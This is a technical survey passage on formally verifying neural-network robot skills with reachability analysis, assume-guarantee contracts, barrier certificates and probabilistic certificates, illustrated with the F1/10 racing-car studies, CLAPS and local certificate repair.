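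The first test used 28 hand-built cases. Twelve hid a forbidden region inside a command, and GARV detected all twelve, which mainly shows that the program works as designed. The other sixteen also produced the expected results. A more informative test used 14 plans from SPINE, a planner that takes instructions in ordinary language, with safety rules from a companion system called RoboGuard. RoboGuard had produced the right rule every time. Five plans received no verdict because the two systems used different command formats. Of the other nine, two passed the check on the listed actions although their routes crossed the construction area.

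Das and colleagues also placed a forbidden region on the shortest route in 30 artificial maps and tested each map with three limits on detours. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 trials. A much simpler program that deletes the region and searches again agreed with GARV in all 90, so GARV's search for a detour adds nothing when the forbidden region is fixed. GARV is needed for rules such as "visit the checkpoint before entering", where deleting the region would also delete the correct route, and for checking every route the robot might take. In one case, two routes were equally short but only the selected one was safe, and GARV correctly did not issue the certificate.

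A certified plan obeys the rule if the action contracts include every route the software can take and the monitor is exact. A missing connection on the map or an undocumented detour voids this guarantee. The experiments checked plans against static maps, with no robot moving. GARV records only which regions the robot enters, so a robot that clips a trolley in a permitted hallway produces the same list of events as one that passes it cleanly. Distinguishing the two requires an execution invariant for the motion inside the hallway.

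## Checking a neural skill's contract by computing reachable states

The sequence rule assumes that each skill's contract has been proved. Reachability analysis can prove a contract for every start state in the precondition $P$, which test runs cannot do because $P$ contains infinitely many states and each run starts from only one. Starting from $P$, a program computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, then repeats this from each new set until the skill ends. The contract holds if every set lies inside $I$ and the last one lies inside $Q$.

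### From one box to the next

In the two-turn example, the contract for the skill "straight" assumes that the robot starts within 0.1 m of the centre line and guarantees that it stays within 0.2 m and ends within 0.05 m. Suppose the skill's policy is a network with two hidden ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The first neuron receives the position $x$ and outputs $h_1$, the second receives $-x$ and outputs $h_2$, and the network commands a sideways speed of $u = -2h_1 + 2h_2$ metres per second. With ten commands a second, the next position is $x + 0.1u$.

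The simplest program tracks a lower and an upper limit for every quantity:

- $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1;
- each hidden neuron therefore outputs between 0 and 0.1;
- $u$ therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2;
- the next position therefore lies between −0.12 and 0.12.

This network always commands $u = -2x$, so the true next position is $0.8x$ and the robot is within 0.08 m of the centre line. The computed set is sound, meaning that it includes every state the robot can reach, but it also includes states the robot can't reach. The excess comes from the last line, which uses the limits on position and command but not the relation between them. To get 0.12, the program combines the rightmost position, 0.1, with the strongest push to the right, 0.2, although the network commands that push only when the robot is at −0.1.

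The second step starts from 0.12 m instead of 0.08 m, and every further step multiplies the computed range by 1.2. After four steps, the computed range extends to 0.207 m, which is outside $I$. By then the real robot is within 0.041 m of the centre line and has already met $Q$. The proof therefore fails even though the contract is true. The error grows with the horizon because each step adds its own overestimate and also treats the previous step's overestimate as positions the robot could start from.

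Better programs keep some of the relations between variables by bounding $u$ with two linear formulas in $x$ instead of two numbers. A simple choice for this network puts $u$ between $-2x - 0.1$ and $-2x + 0.1$. The formulas need some slack because a straight line can't follow the kink in a ReLU. The next position then lies between $0.8x - 0.01$ and $0.8x + 0.01$, so within 0.09 m. The slack shrinks along with the set, so the computed range falls by a tenth per step and fits inside $Q$ after seven steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the same loop for a widely used program that computes such formulas. Each iteration encloses one step of the network and dynamics together, and the iterations produce a tube of sets. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that carries linear formulas in the original start state and all disturbances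 so far across the whole horizon. It first makes a quick pass with plain limits to find the range each formula has to cover.

Relations between variables matter even more when the state has several variables. A robot that has drifted left will usually be pointing right, but a box over position and heading also includes states where it has drifted left and points further left.

The other standard remedy is to cut the start set into pieces and analyse each one separately. If the program with plain limits treats the four quarters of $[-0.1, 0.1]$ separately, the combined results reach only 0.09 m after the first step instead of 0.12 m. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten slices per variable make 10 pieces for one variable and a million for six. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to ease this curse of dimensionality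 by adding backward analysis, which starts from a set of later states and computes which earlier states lead to it, so that the forward analysis has less to do.

A failed proof leaves the question open, since the computed states that break the specification may be ones the skill never reaches. The reachability program CORA therefore begins with random simulated runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA checks that run again with sets, because a simulation also has rounding errors. It attempts the full proof only if no simulated run breaks the specification. If the proof succeeds, the union of all the computed sets is a region that the robot doesn't leave while the skill runs, so an engineer can write it into the contract as $I$.

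### Verisig and the first corner

A real robot moves according to differential equations, and its policy is a network with hundreds of neurons. Flow\*, an existing program for differential equations, encloses the motion in polynomials with an error margin and covers every instant, including those between two commands. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) converts the network into differential equations too, so that Flow\* can analyze both together. The conversion works for neurons that apply a smooth S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A variable $g$ that starts at ½ and changes at the rate $x\,g\,(1-g)$ equals $\sigma(x)$ after one unit of artificial time. Each neuron can therefore be written as a small differential equation, and a network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons becomes a system with $L+1$ modes and $2N$ variables, which Verisig joins to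 the robot's equations. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, whereas that of a rival method based on integer programming grew exponentially.

The same group then tried Verisig on a model racing car, the F1/10, which steers by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest wall in many directions. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that the car would take a single right-angle corner, in a seven-second run, without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. Verisig could handle about 40 of the scanner's 1,081 laser rays. With 41 rays, the researchers had to split the 20 cm start line into 100 pieces, each 2 mm wide. Each piece took over three hours on average, and two didn't finish within a day.

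The network took only about a tenth of the time, and handling the scanner took most of the rest. If the car could be anywhere in a box of states, a ray might hit the side wall or the wall beyond the corner, and each case has a different formula. The program has to follow both, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. The researchers suggested assume-guarantee reasoning to avoid verifying long runs.

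### Contracts at the joints

A simple calculation supports that suggestion. If a program inflates its sets by 2% a step, the final set is 1.8 times as wide as it should be after a 30-step skill, and 380 times as wide after a 300-step plan. Contracts between consecutive skills reset this error. Once the program has shown that the first skill ends inside $Q_1$, and that $Q_1$ lies inside $P_2$, it discards the inflated set and begins the next proof from $P_2$.

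Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for whole race tracks, on a simulation model of the same car. They built the tracks from five kinds of segment, each 1.5 m wide: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. They trained one controller for each of the two right turns. Each controller reads 21 laser rays and sets the steering ten times a second, while the throttle stays constant. For left turns the program mirrors the laser scan and reverses the steering, and on straights it uses the 90-degree controller. For comparison they also trained single networks on one complete track, and none finished a lap safely.

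The car has no map, so a further set of networks, the mode predictor, predicts from the scan which segment the car is in and selects the controller. It is sometimes wrong, because the rays reach only 5 m and far from a sharp turn the scan looks just like that of a straight segment. The researchers proved that the car is safe with whatever the predictor selects, by applying the conditions below to the predictor and all the controllers together. They didn't try to prove that the predictor itself is correct.

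Let $P_q$ and $Q_q$ be the start and end regions for segment type $q$, let $S$ be the states in which the car keeps clear of the walls, and let $E$ be the states at the end of a segment, where the next one begins. The first condition is that, for each segment type,

$$\forall s_0 \in P_q\ \ \exists\, t > 0:\quad s(t) \in Q_q,\quad s(t') \in S \text{ for } 0 \le t' \le t,\quad s(t') \notin E \text{ for } 0 \le t' < t.$$

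From every permitted start, the car drives safely to the end region. The last clause rules out crossing the end of the segment somewhere outside $Q_q$ beforehand. This is a skill contract with $S$ in the place of $I$, and the checking program adds the time bound. The second condition is the one for handovers:

$$\forall s \in Q_q,\ \forall s \to s':\quad s' \in P_{q'},$$

where $s'$ is the same physical state measured from the start of the next segment, and $q'$ is the type of that segment. Since any type may follow any other, the condition has to hold for all 25 pairs. It is cheap to check, because the regions are boxes and it is enough to test their corners.

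The theorem is that if the car starts in one of the regions $P_q$, all the end regions lie in $E$, and both conditions hold, then the car never leaves $S$ and always keeps progressing from one segment to the next. The argument is the same as for the sequence rule, so one proof per segment type covers tracks of any length, with the segments in any order.

### Finding the regions

Choosing the boxes by hand is difficult because changing one end region affects the start region of every segment that may follow. Ivanov and colleagues use a program to infer the boxes from simulated runs. It begins with the smallest boxes the task allows, starts runs from random points inside them, and collects two kinds of examples. An unsafe example is a start from which the car crashed, so the start region must exclude it. An implication example is a pair of states $(s, s')$ where a run that started at $s$ arrived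 at $s'$, so if the start region contains $s$, the end region must contain $s'$. The joints between segments also supply implication examples, because a state in an end region must also lie in the start region of the next segment.

Suppose a start region extends from 0.78 to 0.80 m from the left wall, and a run from 0.79 m ends at 0.76 m. The program expands the end region to include 0.76 m, then expands the start regions to match, because the next segment may begin there. It then tests runs from the wider start regions. If they all end between 0.76 and 0.80 m, the boxes are consistent with the examples. If a box must grow to include an unsafe example, the program reports failure. For a given set of examples, the program finds the smallest consistent boxes if any exist, in at most as many rounds as there are implication examples.

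These boxes are only guesses, since the next simulated run might show they are wrong. The samples provide a candidate, which the reachability proof must then establish for every state. The researchers had to enlarge the boxes slightly before the proof, because the computed sets are wider than the true ones and need room to fit inside the end region.

The resulting start region was 8 cm wide on the 1.5 m track. The car's heading could vary by about a third of a degree in total, and its speed had to be exactly 2.4 m/s. So the car may begin a segment only if it is close to the middle and pointing almost straight ahead. Training had to produce controllers that leave each turn in that condition, and the reward penalized distance from the middle of the lane. The researchers repeated the procedure three or four times, with different rewards, before a proof succeeded.

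### What the proof cost

At ten commands a second and 2.4 m/s, the car travels 24 cm between commands, so it may be up to 24 cm into a new segment before the program can react. To allow for this, the researchers extended the start region by 0.25 m along the track. This made the starting position uncertain along the track as well as across it. They divided the added length into 50 slices of 5 mm, which, combined with the 20 slices across the track, raised the number of sub-problems per turn from 20 to 1,000. They ran the proof with and without this extension.

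| Turn | Sub-problems | Average hours for each | Sub-problems without the delay | Average hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 5.8 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 7.1 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 11.4 | 20 | 2.9 |

Checking the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, or 19 days if all 80 cores of the researchers' machine ran continuously. Without the delay, the total was about 208 hours. The sharper turns were harder to check because they open onto more space, where rays can hit more walls. Some sub-problems split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

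The networks accounted for about 5% of the computation time, and the laser scan for the other 95%. In a second version of the experiment, the controllers received the car's true position and heading instead of a scan. The start region could then be 30 cm wide, and each turn needed 24 sub-problems, which took under five minutes each on average. Including the scan's 21 distances raised the time from minutes to hours, even though each distance has a known formula. A camera image is harder still, because no known formula gives every pixel from the state of the car.

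### Straights of any length

A straight can be any length, so no fixed number of steps covers every straight. When Ivanov and colleagues looked for an inductive invariant instead, they met the same obstacle that arose with the corridor robot's lane. If the region ends 0.85 m from the left wall, a car on that edge pointing 0.005 radians to the right leaves the region as soon as it moves, even though the controller steers it back a few steps later.

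They used a set that the car returns to instead. Let $C$ be the end region of the straight with the distance along the track left out, so that it restricts only sideways position, heading and speed. Inside $C$ they chose a smaller set $R$ and proved that

- from every start in $P$, the car safely reaches $R$ before even the shortest permitted straight ends;
- from every state in $R$, the car comes back to $R$ further along the track, and stays in $C$ on the way.

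After the first arrival in $R$ the car is always in $C$, so it meets the end condition wherever the straight ends. The second proof took about two and a half minutes and is needed only once, because the scan on a straight doesn't depend on how far along the car is.

$R$ and the states the car passes through between consecutive visits to $R$ together form an inductive invariant. The method's advantage is that nobody has to describe this awkwardly shaped set in advance.

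### Since 2021

In the F1/10 study, the track determines which skill comes next, whereas the robot can choose in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The robot has one trained controller for each region it may have to visit, and its task is written in temporal logic. One example is a drone delivery to two places in a fixed order while avoiding three buildings. A program translates the task into an automaton whose transitions are problems of the form "reach this region while avoiding those". It then searches for a sequence of controllers, using reachable sets to check that each one completes its part from every possible state. If it finds such a sequence, the robot completes the task with probability one from every state in the given start set.

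The method needs only a simulator and an upper bound on the disturbances, not the robot's equations. But it can miss a sequence that would have worked, and each answer applies to only one task and one set of start states, whereas the F1/10 theorem covers every track.

The gain in size has been much larger for the network itself. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which applies contracts inside a network. CoVeNN cuts a deep network into consecutive parts and verifies them in order, using the range guaranteed for one part's outputs as the range assumed for the next part's inputs. This saves memory, the usual limit on verifying large networks.

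The difficulty is again finding a good condition for the joint. In the paper's worked example, a rough first analysis puts the two values at the joint within ±5 and ±10, which is too wide to prove the property of the whole network. Sampled inputs produce values only within ±2 and ±4, but other inputs could produce values outside those ranges. CoVeNN guesses ranges in between, ±3 and ±5, and runs the verifier on them. The proof fails, but the verifier's output includes how far it fell short, and CoVeNN widens the ranges by that amount, to ±4 and ±7. The verifier proves these ranges, which are narrow enough for the second part. As with the start regions on the track, the method uses samples to guess the condition and then proves it.

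CoVeNN verified 95 of 140 test properties, while the better of two leading verifiers verified 14 on its own. On a 110-layer network, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties, and the other two verifiers ran out of memory or time on all 20. However, these are image networks, and the properties concern a single pass from input to output, for instance that small changes to a picture don't change its label. The tests involve no robot, and no output is fed back as a later input. Analyzing the network took 5% of the time in the F1/10 proof, so a faster method for networks alone would have saved little time there.

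The best record of progress on complete control loops is a yearly friendly competition between verification programs. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noted speed-ups of up to a factor of ten on some earlier problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four programs and 12 problems, the same 12 as in 2025. In one problem, a car must keep its distance when the car in front brakes. This problem has six state variables, a controller with five layers of 20 neurons each, and a horizon of five seconds. In another, a simple vehicle with four state variables and a controller with one layer of 500 neurons must reach a target within ten seconds. In both, the controller receives a few exact quantities such as speed and distance.

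The programs are now quick on problems of this kind. *Closing the Loop* reports successful runs of between 2.4 and 20 seconds for an attitude controller with six state variables and 30 time steps, although two other attempts ended without an answer. Some of the speed comes from graphics processors, which can analyse many pieces of a start set at once.

Verification of skills has become much faster since 2021, but the skills being verified are hardly larger. The latest release of NNV, a long-established verification program, shows the same pattern. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists new support for video, graphs and perturbed network weights, but no new kind of robot dynamics. It also adds a mode that estimates from samples where a full proof would take too long. Manganaris and colleagues judge that nobody has yet applied assume-guarantee contracts to learned policies at the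 scale that practical robots need. A proof is now realistic for a skill with few state variables, a small network and a horizon of a few seconds, but none of these results comes close to covering a policy that takes camera images as input and moves an arm with a dozen joints.

### The model inside the proof

Each of these proofs is about a model of the robot. In the F1/10 studies, the model is four differential equations with constant throttle, no disturbance, and no sideways wheel slip. The 2019 study left out the slip angle because most verification programs couldn't process the function that describes it, and the researchers saw no significant loss of accuracy at low speed. The scanner is also modeled, with each ray returning the exact distance to the wall. All of this is part of the contract's environment assumption $A$.

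The software adds its own assumptions. Immrax, one of the four programs in the 2026 competition, models the controller as updating its command continuously, so its proofs don't account for the wait between commands.

An engineer can relax the model by adding a disturbance, which enlarges the computed sets at every step. Suppose wheel slip moves the robot in the "straight" example sideways by up to 5 mm per step. At each step, its true range shrinks to 0.8 of its width and then gains 5 mm, so the robot is certain to be inside $Q$ after five steps instead of four. With 1 cm of slip, the range approaches 5 cm but never reaches it, so the contract is false and a better program could not prove it. Wang and colleagues include such a bound in their method. They also drove ground robots on slippery floors to test how the composed controllers handled an effect missing from the simulator.

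The 2019 study contains the most direct test of whether verified controllers are safe on the real car. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers with 21 rays, verified seven of them, and drove all 12 in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. About nine in ten runs were safe when most shiny surfaces were covered. With those surfaces uncovered, five of the verified controllers were each safe in nine of ten runs, one was safe in two, and one was safe in none. A controller whose verification had timed out was safe in eight.

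The cause was rays bouncing off shiny surfaces and not returning, which made the scanner report open space where there was a wall. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the verified controller stayed safe in only 24% of runs; it had crashed on every real run in the ordinary hallway. The researchers could have included missing rays in the model, but they couldn't train a controller that handled them, so they had no such controller to verify.

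## Checking a neural skill's contract with a certificate function

A reachability proof tracks the robot's possible states step by step, so longer runs require more computation and produce larger overestimates of those states. A certificate function assigns a number to every state, so we can prove the contract by checking that no single step can move this number across a threshold. A check that covers every state in a region holds for runs of any length. However, this method requires finding a suitable function first, and checking a whole region takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables.

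### The barrier conditions

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ from states to real numbers. For a skill with contract $(P, I, Q)$ under the environment assumption $A$, it has to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
&B(s) \le 0 && \text{for every } s \in P,\\
&B(s) > 0 && \text{for every } s \notin I,\\
&B(f(s, \pi(s), w)) \le 0 && \text{for every } s \notin Q \text{ with } B(s) \le 0 \text{ and every } w \text{ that } A \text{ allows.}
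\end{aligned}$$

Let $J$ be the set of states with $B(s) \le 0$. The first condition puts $P$ inside $J$, the second puts $J$ inside $I$, and the third ensures that no step leads out of $J$ before the skill reaches $Q$ and stops. $J$ is therefore an inductive invariant between $P$ and $I$, which proves that the execution invariant holds. A barrier certificate represents such a set as a formula or a network.

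Many papers use a stronger one-step condition. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the next value of $B$ to be at most $\lambda B(s)$, for a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, from every state that is not unsafe. Where $B$ is at most 0, this implies the condition above. It also restricts states with positive $B$, which the skill never visits if it starts in $P$. In return, if $\lambda$ is below 1, a robot knocked slightly out of $J$ drifts back towards it, provided it stays clear of the unsafe states.

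### Reaching the end of the skill

A parked robot can satisfy all the barrier conditions. To prove that the skill arrives in $Q$, we need a function $V$ that falls by a fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$ at each step. For every $s$ in $J$ outside $Q$, and every $w$ that $A$ allows,

$$V(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad V(f(s, \pi(s), w)) \le V(s) - \varepsilon.$$

After $t$ steps without reaching $Q$, the value of $V$ is at most $V(s_0) - t\varepsilon$. Since $V$ can't be negative outside $Q$, $t$ is at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$, and the robot enters $Q$ within $V(s_0)/\varepsilon + 1$ steps. If this bound is at most $T$ for every start in $P$, then $B$ and $V$ together prove the whole contract. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions, which also decrease along every run, but these usually prove only that a system approaches its goal in the limit, without bounding how long it takes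 to get there.

### The skill "straight" with wheel slip

The skill "straight" steers the robot back towards the centre line, and wheel slip pushes it sideways. With the distance $x$ from the centre line in decimetres, the motion is

$$x' = 0.8x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1,$$

where $x'$ is the position one step later. The contract has $P = [-1, 1]$, $I = [-2, 2]$ and $Q = [-0.5, 0.5]$.

One candidate is $B(x) = |x| - c$. After one step from any position with $|x| \le c$, the robot is at most $0.8c + 0.1$ from the centre line, which is at most $c$ exactly when $c \ge 0.5$. So $[-0.5, 0.5]$ is the smallest interval around zero that is closed under the dynamics, meaning that no step leads out of it. For the contract of "straight", $c$ must also be between 1 and 2, so that $J$ contains $P$ and lies inside $I$. With $c = 1$, a step from the edge ends at most 0.9 from the centre line.

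Suppose the floor is a little more slippery and $|w|$ can be 0.12. "Straight" still keeps its invariant, since a step from 1 ends at 0.92 at most. But a skill meant to hold the robot within 0.5 of the centre line now fails. From 0.5, repeated worst-case slips move the robot to 0.52, then 0.536, and on towards 0.6, where $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.6$. The smallest closed interval has grown to $[-0.6, 0.6]$. Starting nearer the middle only delays the failure, since even from the centre line, nine of the largest slips in the same direction carry the robot to 0.519. Random slips would rarely line up like that, so a long series of test runs could easily miss the failure.

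The arrival check again assumes a slip of at most 0.1. The distance $|x|$ falls by at least $0.2|x| - 0.1$ per step, but this bound approaches zero as $|x|$ approaches 0.5, so there is no fixed $\varepsilon$ of guaranteed decrease. No other function would work either, because the reachable sets already showed that the contract is false with this much slip (1 cm). Widening $Q$ to $[-0.6, 0.6]$ solves this, and a turn may still follow, since turns can start from anywhere within 0.8. Outside the new $Q$, the function $V(x) = |x| - 0.6$ is positive and falls by at least 0.02 per step. It starts at 0.4 or less, so the robot arrives within 21 steps.

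The true worst case is eight steps. A better function proves exactly that:

$$V(x) = \log_{1.25}\big(10\,(|x| - 0.5)\big) \ \text{ outside } Q, \qquad V(x) = -1 \ \text{ inside } Q.$$

The certificate falls by at least 1 per step and starts at 7.2 or less. The skill and its contract are the same in both proofs, so a planner can lose more than half of its time budget to a poor choice of certificate.

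### Training the policy and the certificate together

Nobody can guess $B$ for a legged robot in this way. Older automatic methods search for polynomials, which limits them to systems with polynomial equations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives this limit as a reason for using a neural network as the certificate. Networks can represent many more functions, but ReLU networks have kinks, so the usual continuous-time condition on the derivative of $B$ does not apply at every state. The discrete-time condition compares two values of $B$ and needs no derivative.

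A program usually trains the policy and the certificate at the same time. It samples states and adds a penalty wherever a condition fails, for instance $\max(B(s), 0)$ for each sampled state in $P$. Adjusting both networks to lower the total penalty changes the robot's behaviour as well as the function, so the policy moves towards one that has a certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, put this training inside a loop:

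1. A learner trains the two networks on a finite set of states.
2. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
3. If it finds states where a condition fails, it adds these counterexamples to the training set and the learner resumes.
4. If it finds none, the program returns the policy with its certificate.

The verifier has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many calculations, so it evaluates the conditions on a grid and requires them to hold with a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. This margin depends on the Lipschitz constants of the functions involved, which limit how much each function's value can change per unit of distance.

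In the scalar example, with $B(x) = |x| - 1$ and a slip of at most 0.1, the largest possible next value of $B$ is $0.8|x| - 0.9$, which changes by at most 0.8 per unit of distance. Nine evenly spaced grid points from −1 to 1 put every position within 0.125 of a grid point, where the value differs by at most 0.1. A value of −0.1 or less at all nine points is therefore enough, and the two end points just meet this bound. For the interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the value at the edge is exactly 0, so no grid is fine enough to confirm the certificate, even though the interval is closed. A grid check works only if the certificate has some slack. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of pieces of a start set. Žikelić and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large Lipschitz constants to the training, because smoother networks allow a coarser grid.

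### Trained and verified certificates

Without the verifier, the loop produces a function that satisfies the conditions at the states it trained on. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a line of research that omits the verifier, based on the intuition that violations will tend towards zero as the data grow. But a single state in $J$ from which a step leads outside $J$ invalidates the barrier proof, and the policy may steer many runs through that state.

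Verification requires a model of the robot. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, consider the case where no model is available and engineers can only run the system. They cannot prove correctness at every state, so they use the certificate as an early warning. A monitor checks each run and reports a state if the robot is unsafe there or if a certificate condition fails. It uses two successive observations to estimate how fast $B$ changes. A car that drives fast towards a wall can break a certificate condition well before it hits anything, so the monitor can also collect the states that lead up to a crash. A second monitor predicts how soon a violation may occur.

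Those states become new training data, and the cycle repeats until the monitor detects no more violations. In experiments on two control tasks, this raised the share of safe runs. But the stopping rule depends on which runs were monitored, so the contract is only an estimate.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

The conditions so far have to hold for the worst disturbance. If engineers know how the disturbance is distributed, they can prove a weaker contract that holds with at least a given probability. Žikelić and colleagues do this with a reach-avoid supermartingale, which does the work of both $B$ and $V$. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. In the notation of a skill contract, with constants $\lambda > 1$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, the four conditions are

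$$\begin{aligned}
&V(s) \ge 0 && \text{for every state } s,\\
&V(s) \le 1 && \text{for every } s \in P,\\
&V(s) \ge \lambda && \text{for every } s \notin I,\\
&\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(s,\pi(s),w))\big] \le V(s) - \varepsilon && \text{for every } s \notin Q \text{ with } V(s) \le \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

Together they imply that the robot reaches $Q$ without leaving $I$ with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$. We can treat a run as ending when it first reaches $Q$ or a state where $V$ is at least $\lambda$. Until then, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, runs last at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. If a fraction $q$ of runs end with $V$ at $\lambda$ or above, the average final value is at least $q\lambda$. That average can't exceed the starting value, so $q\lambda \le 1$. The other runs reach $Q$ without leaving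 $I$, because $V$ is at least $\lambda$ everywhere outside $I$.

A guarantee of 90% thus requires $\lambda = 10$, and a guarantee of 99.9% requires $\lambda = 1{,}000$. The higher guarantee makes $V$ hard for a network to learn, because $V$ must rise from 1 to 1,000 between the start region and the nearest wall.

Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound from the same function. They show that the fixed average fall is equivalent to a proportional one, in which the expected next value is at most $\gamma V(s)$ for some $\gamma < 1$, provided $V$ also stays above some positive number outside $Q$. Suppose the robot moves at most $\Delta$ per step and $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$. Then $V$ rises by at most $L_V\Delta$ per step and cannot get from 1 to $\lambda$ in fewer than

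$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{\lambda - 1}{L_V \Delta} \right\rfloor$$

steps. The quantity $V(s_t)/\gamma^t$ is still a supermartingale while the run lasts. At a failure it is at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$, so the argument with averages now gives

$$\Pr[\text{reach } Q \text{ inside } I] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

The researchers illustrate the bound with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $L_V = 5$. With these values, $\lambda = 10$ gives 91.7% instead of 90%, and $\lambda = 100$ gives 99.86% instead of 99%. Their table uses $N = 2\lambda$, which makes its figures slightly higher. A guarantee of 99.9% needs $\lambda$ of about 110 rather than 1,000. The improvement matters most for plans with many skills, where each skill has to be very reliable.

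### CLAPS and the nine rooms

CLAPS, an algorithm Žikelić and colleagues built on this bound, trains and certifies a separate policy for each part of a task. The user writes the task in SPECTRL, a small language with constructs for reaching a region, staying inside a region meanwhile, doing tasks in sequence, and choosing between tasks. CLAPS translates the task into an acyclic graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge carries the set of states the robot may occupy on the way. An edge is therefore a skill contract without a deadline, where $P$ is the region at its start, $Q$ is the region at its end, and $I$ is the set of states allowed along it. Handovers work automatically because each edge begins in the region where the previous one ends.

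CLAPS works through the vertices in order from the start. For each edge into a vertex, it runs the training loop repeatedly to search for the highest probability it can certify. It multiplies that probability by the best bound for reaching the edge's starting vertex, and keeps the largest product among the incoming edges. The product is valid even if failures on different edges are dependent, because each edge's bound holds from every state in its start region, wherever the previous skill ended. If the bound for a vertex is below the target for the whole task, CLAPS trains no policies for edges out of it, since later edges can only lower the bound.

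The researchers tested CLAPS on Stochastic Nine Rooms, a simulated three-by-three grid of rooms with walls that the agent must not touch. The grid is 3 units on each side. The agent moves up to about 0.1 units per step in each direction, with random noise, and has to get from one corner room to the diagonally opposite one. A single policy trained for the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the loop could not certify it with any probability.

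CLAPS then had four hours to certify each edge between rooms. It certified nine, with bounds from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete route used three edges, with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a bound of 33.0% for the whole task. Another route, through five certified edges, would have given 19.5%. CLAPS could not certify every edge of the simplest route, through the bottom right room, so a person dividing the task by hand might well have chosen a division with no proof.

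A guaranteed success rate of 33% is too low for deploying a robot. In the researchers' plots, none of the composed policy's runs touched a wall, so the real success rate is probably much higher than the bound. Guaranteeing 99% over three equally reliable skills would require a bound of about 99.7% on each, far above any bound CLAPS certified here.

The proof also has requirements that many robots do not meet. Engineers must know the dynamics function, its Lipschitz constant and the noise distribution, and the state space must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. For the tighter bound, they must also supply the largest step $\Delta$. The test environment had only two state variables, which kept the grid small. CLAPS may also fail to return a policy even when a good one exists.

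### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate covers only the unsafe states engineers knew about when they computed it. If someone leaves a second trolley in the corridor, $B$ may be negative at positions where the robot would now hit it. Retraining everything restores the proof but can take a long time. Lv and colleagues instead repair the certificate in a box around the new obstacle and keep the original policy and certificate elsewhere. The joined certificate is valid only if the one-step condition also holds when the robot crosses the edge of the box in either direction.

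The program first tries the repair that takes the least computation. A network's output is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer. If the program holds everything up to that layer constant, the conditions at the grid points become linear inequalities in the output weights, which a standard linear programming solver can solve in seconds. If no weights work, the program also adjusts the policy inside the box. If that fails too, it retrains both networks there from scratch.

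| Benchmark | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed within 2 hours | 932 s | 86 s |

Local repair succeeded for all five obstacles that Lv and colleagues added to each benchmark. Full retraining succeeded only for the first obstacle, and only on three benchmarks. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times matches those three cases, where individual speed-ups range from 3.5 to 26 times. Later repairs were faster because they could start from an earlier local certificate.

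The repair depends on the size of the box. On the mountain car and the pendulum, a box at 0.6 times the default size left too little room for any repair, while one at 1.4 times the default forced local retraining. A robot would also have to wait outside the box while the program ran, which took between ten seconds and a quarter of an hour in these tests. The repair restores only the invariant. The average reward fell by 16.2% after five obstacles, and the barrier conditions don't prove that the robot still reaches its goal, so a skill contract would also need a new $V$.

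### Transferring a certificate

Another way to handle new obstacles is to compute one certificate in coordinates relative to an obstacle and reuse it for each one. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) shows when this is valid. Its certificates are control barrier functions, which require only that some permitted command satisfies the one-step condition, so a program can correct a policy's commands at run time.

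The relative coordinates must contain enough information to determine their own rates of change. For example, a small aircraft approaching an obstacle from above can brake with its engines, but one approaching from below can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it down. If the coordinates contain the distance and speed but not the direction to the obstacle, the certificate has the same value in both cases and is wrong in one of them. In the experiments, aircraft with such coordinates flew into obstacles.

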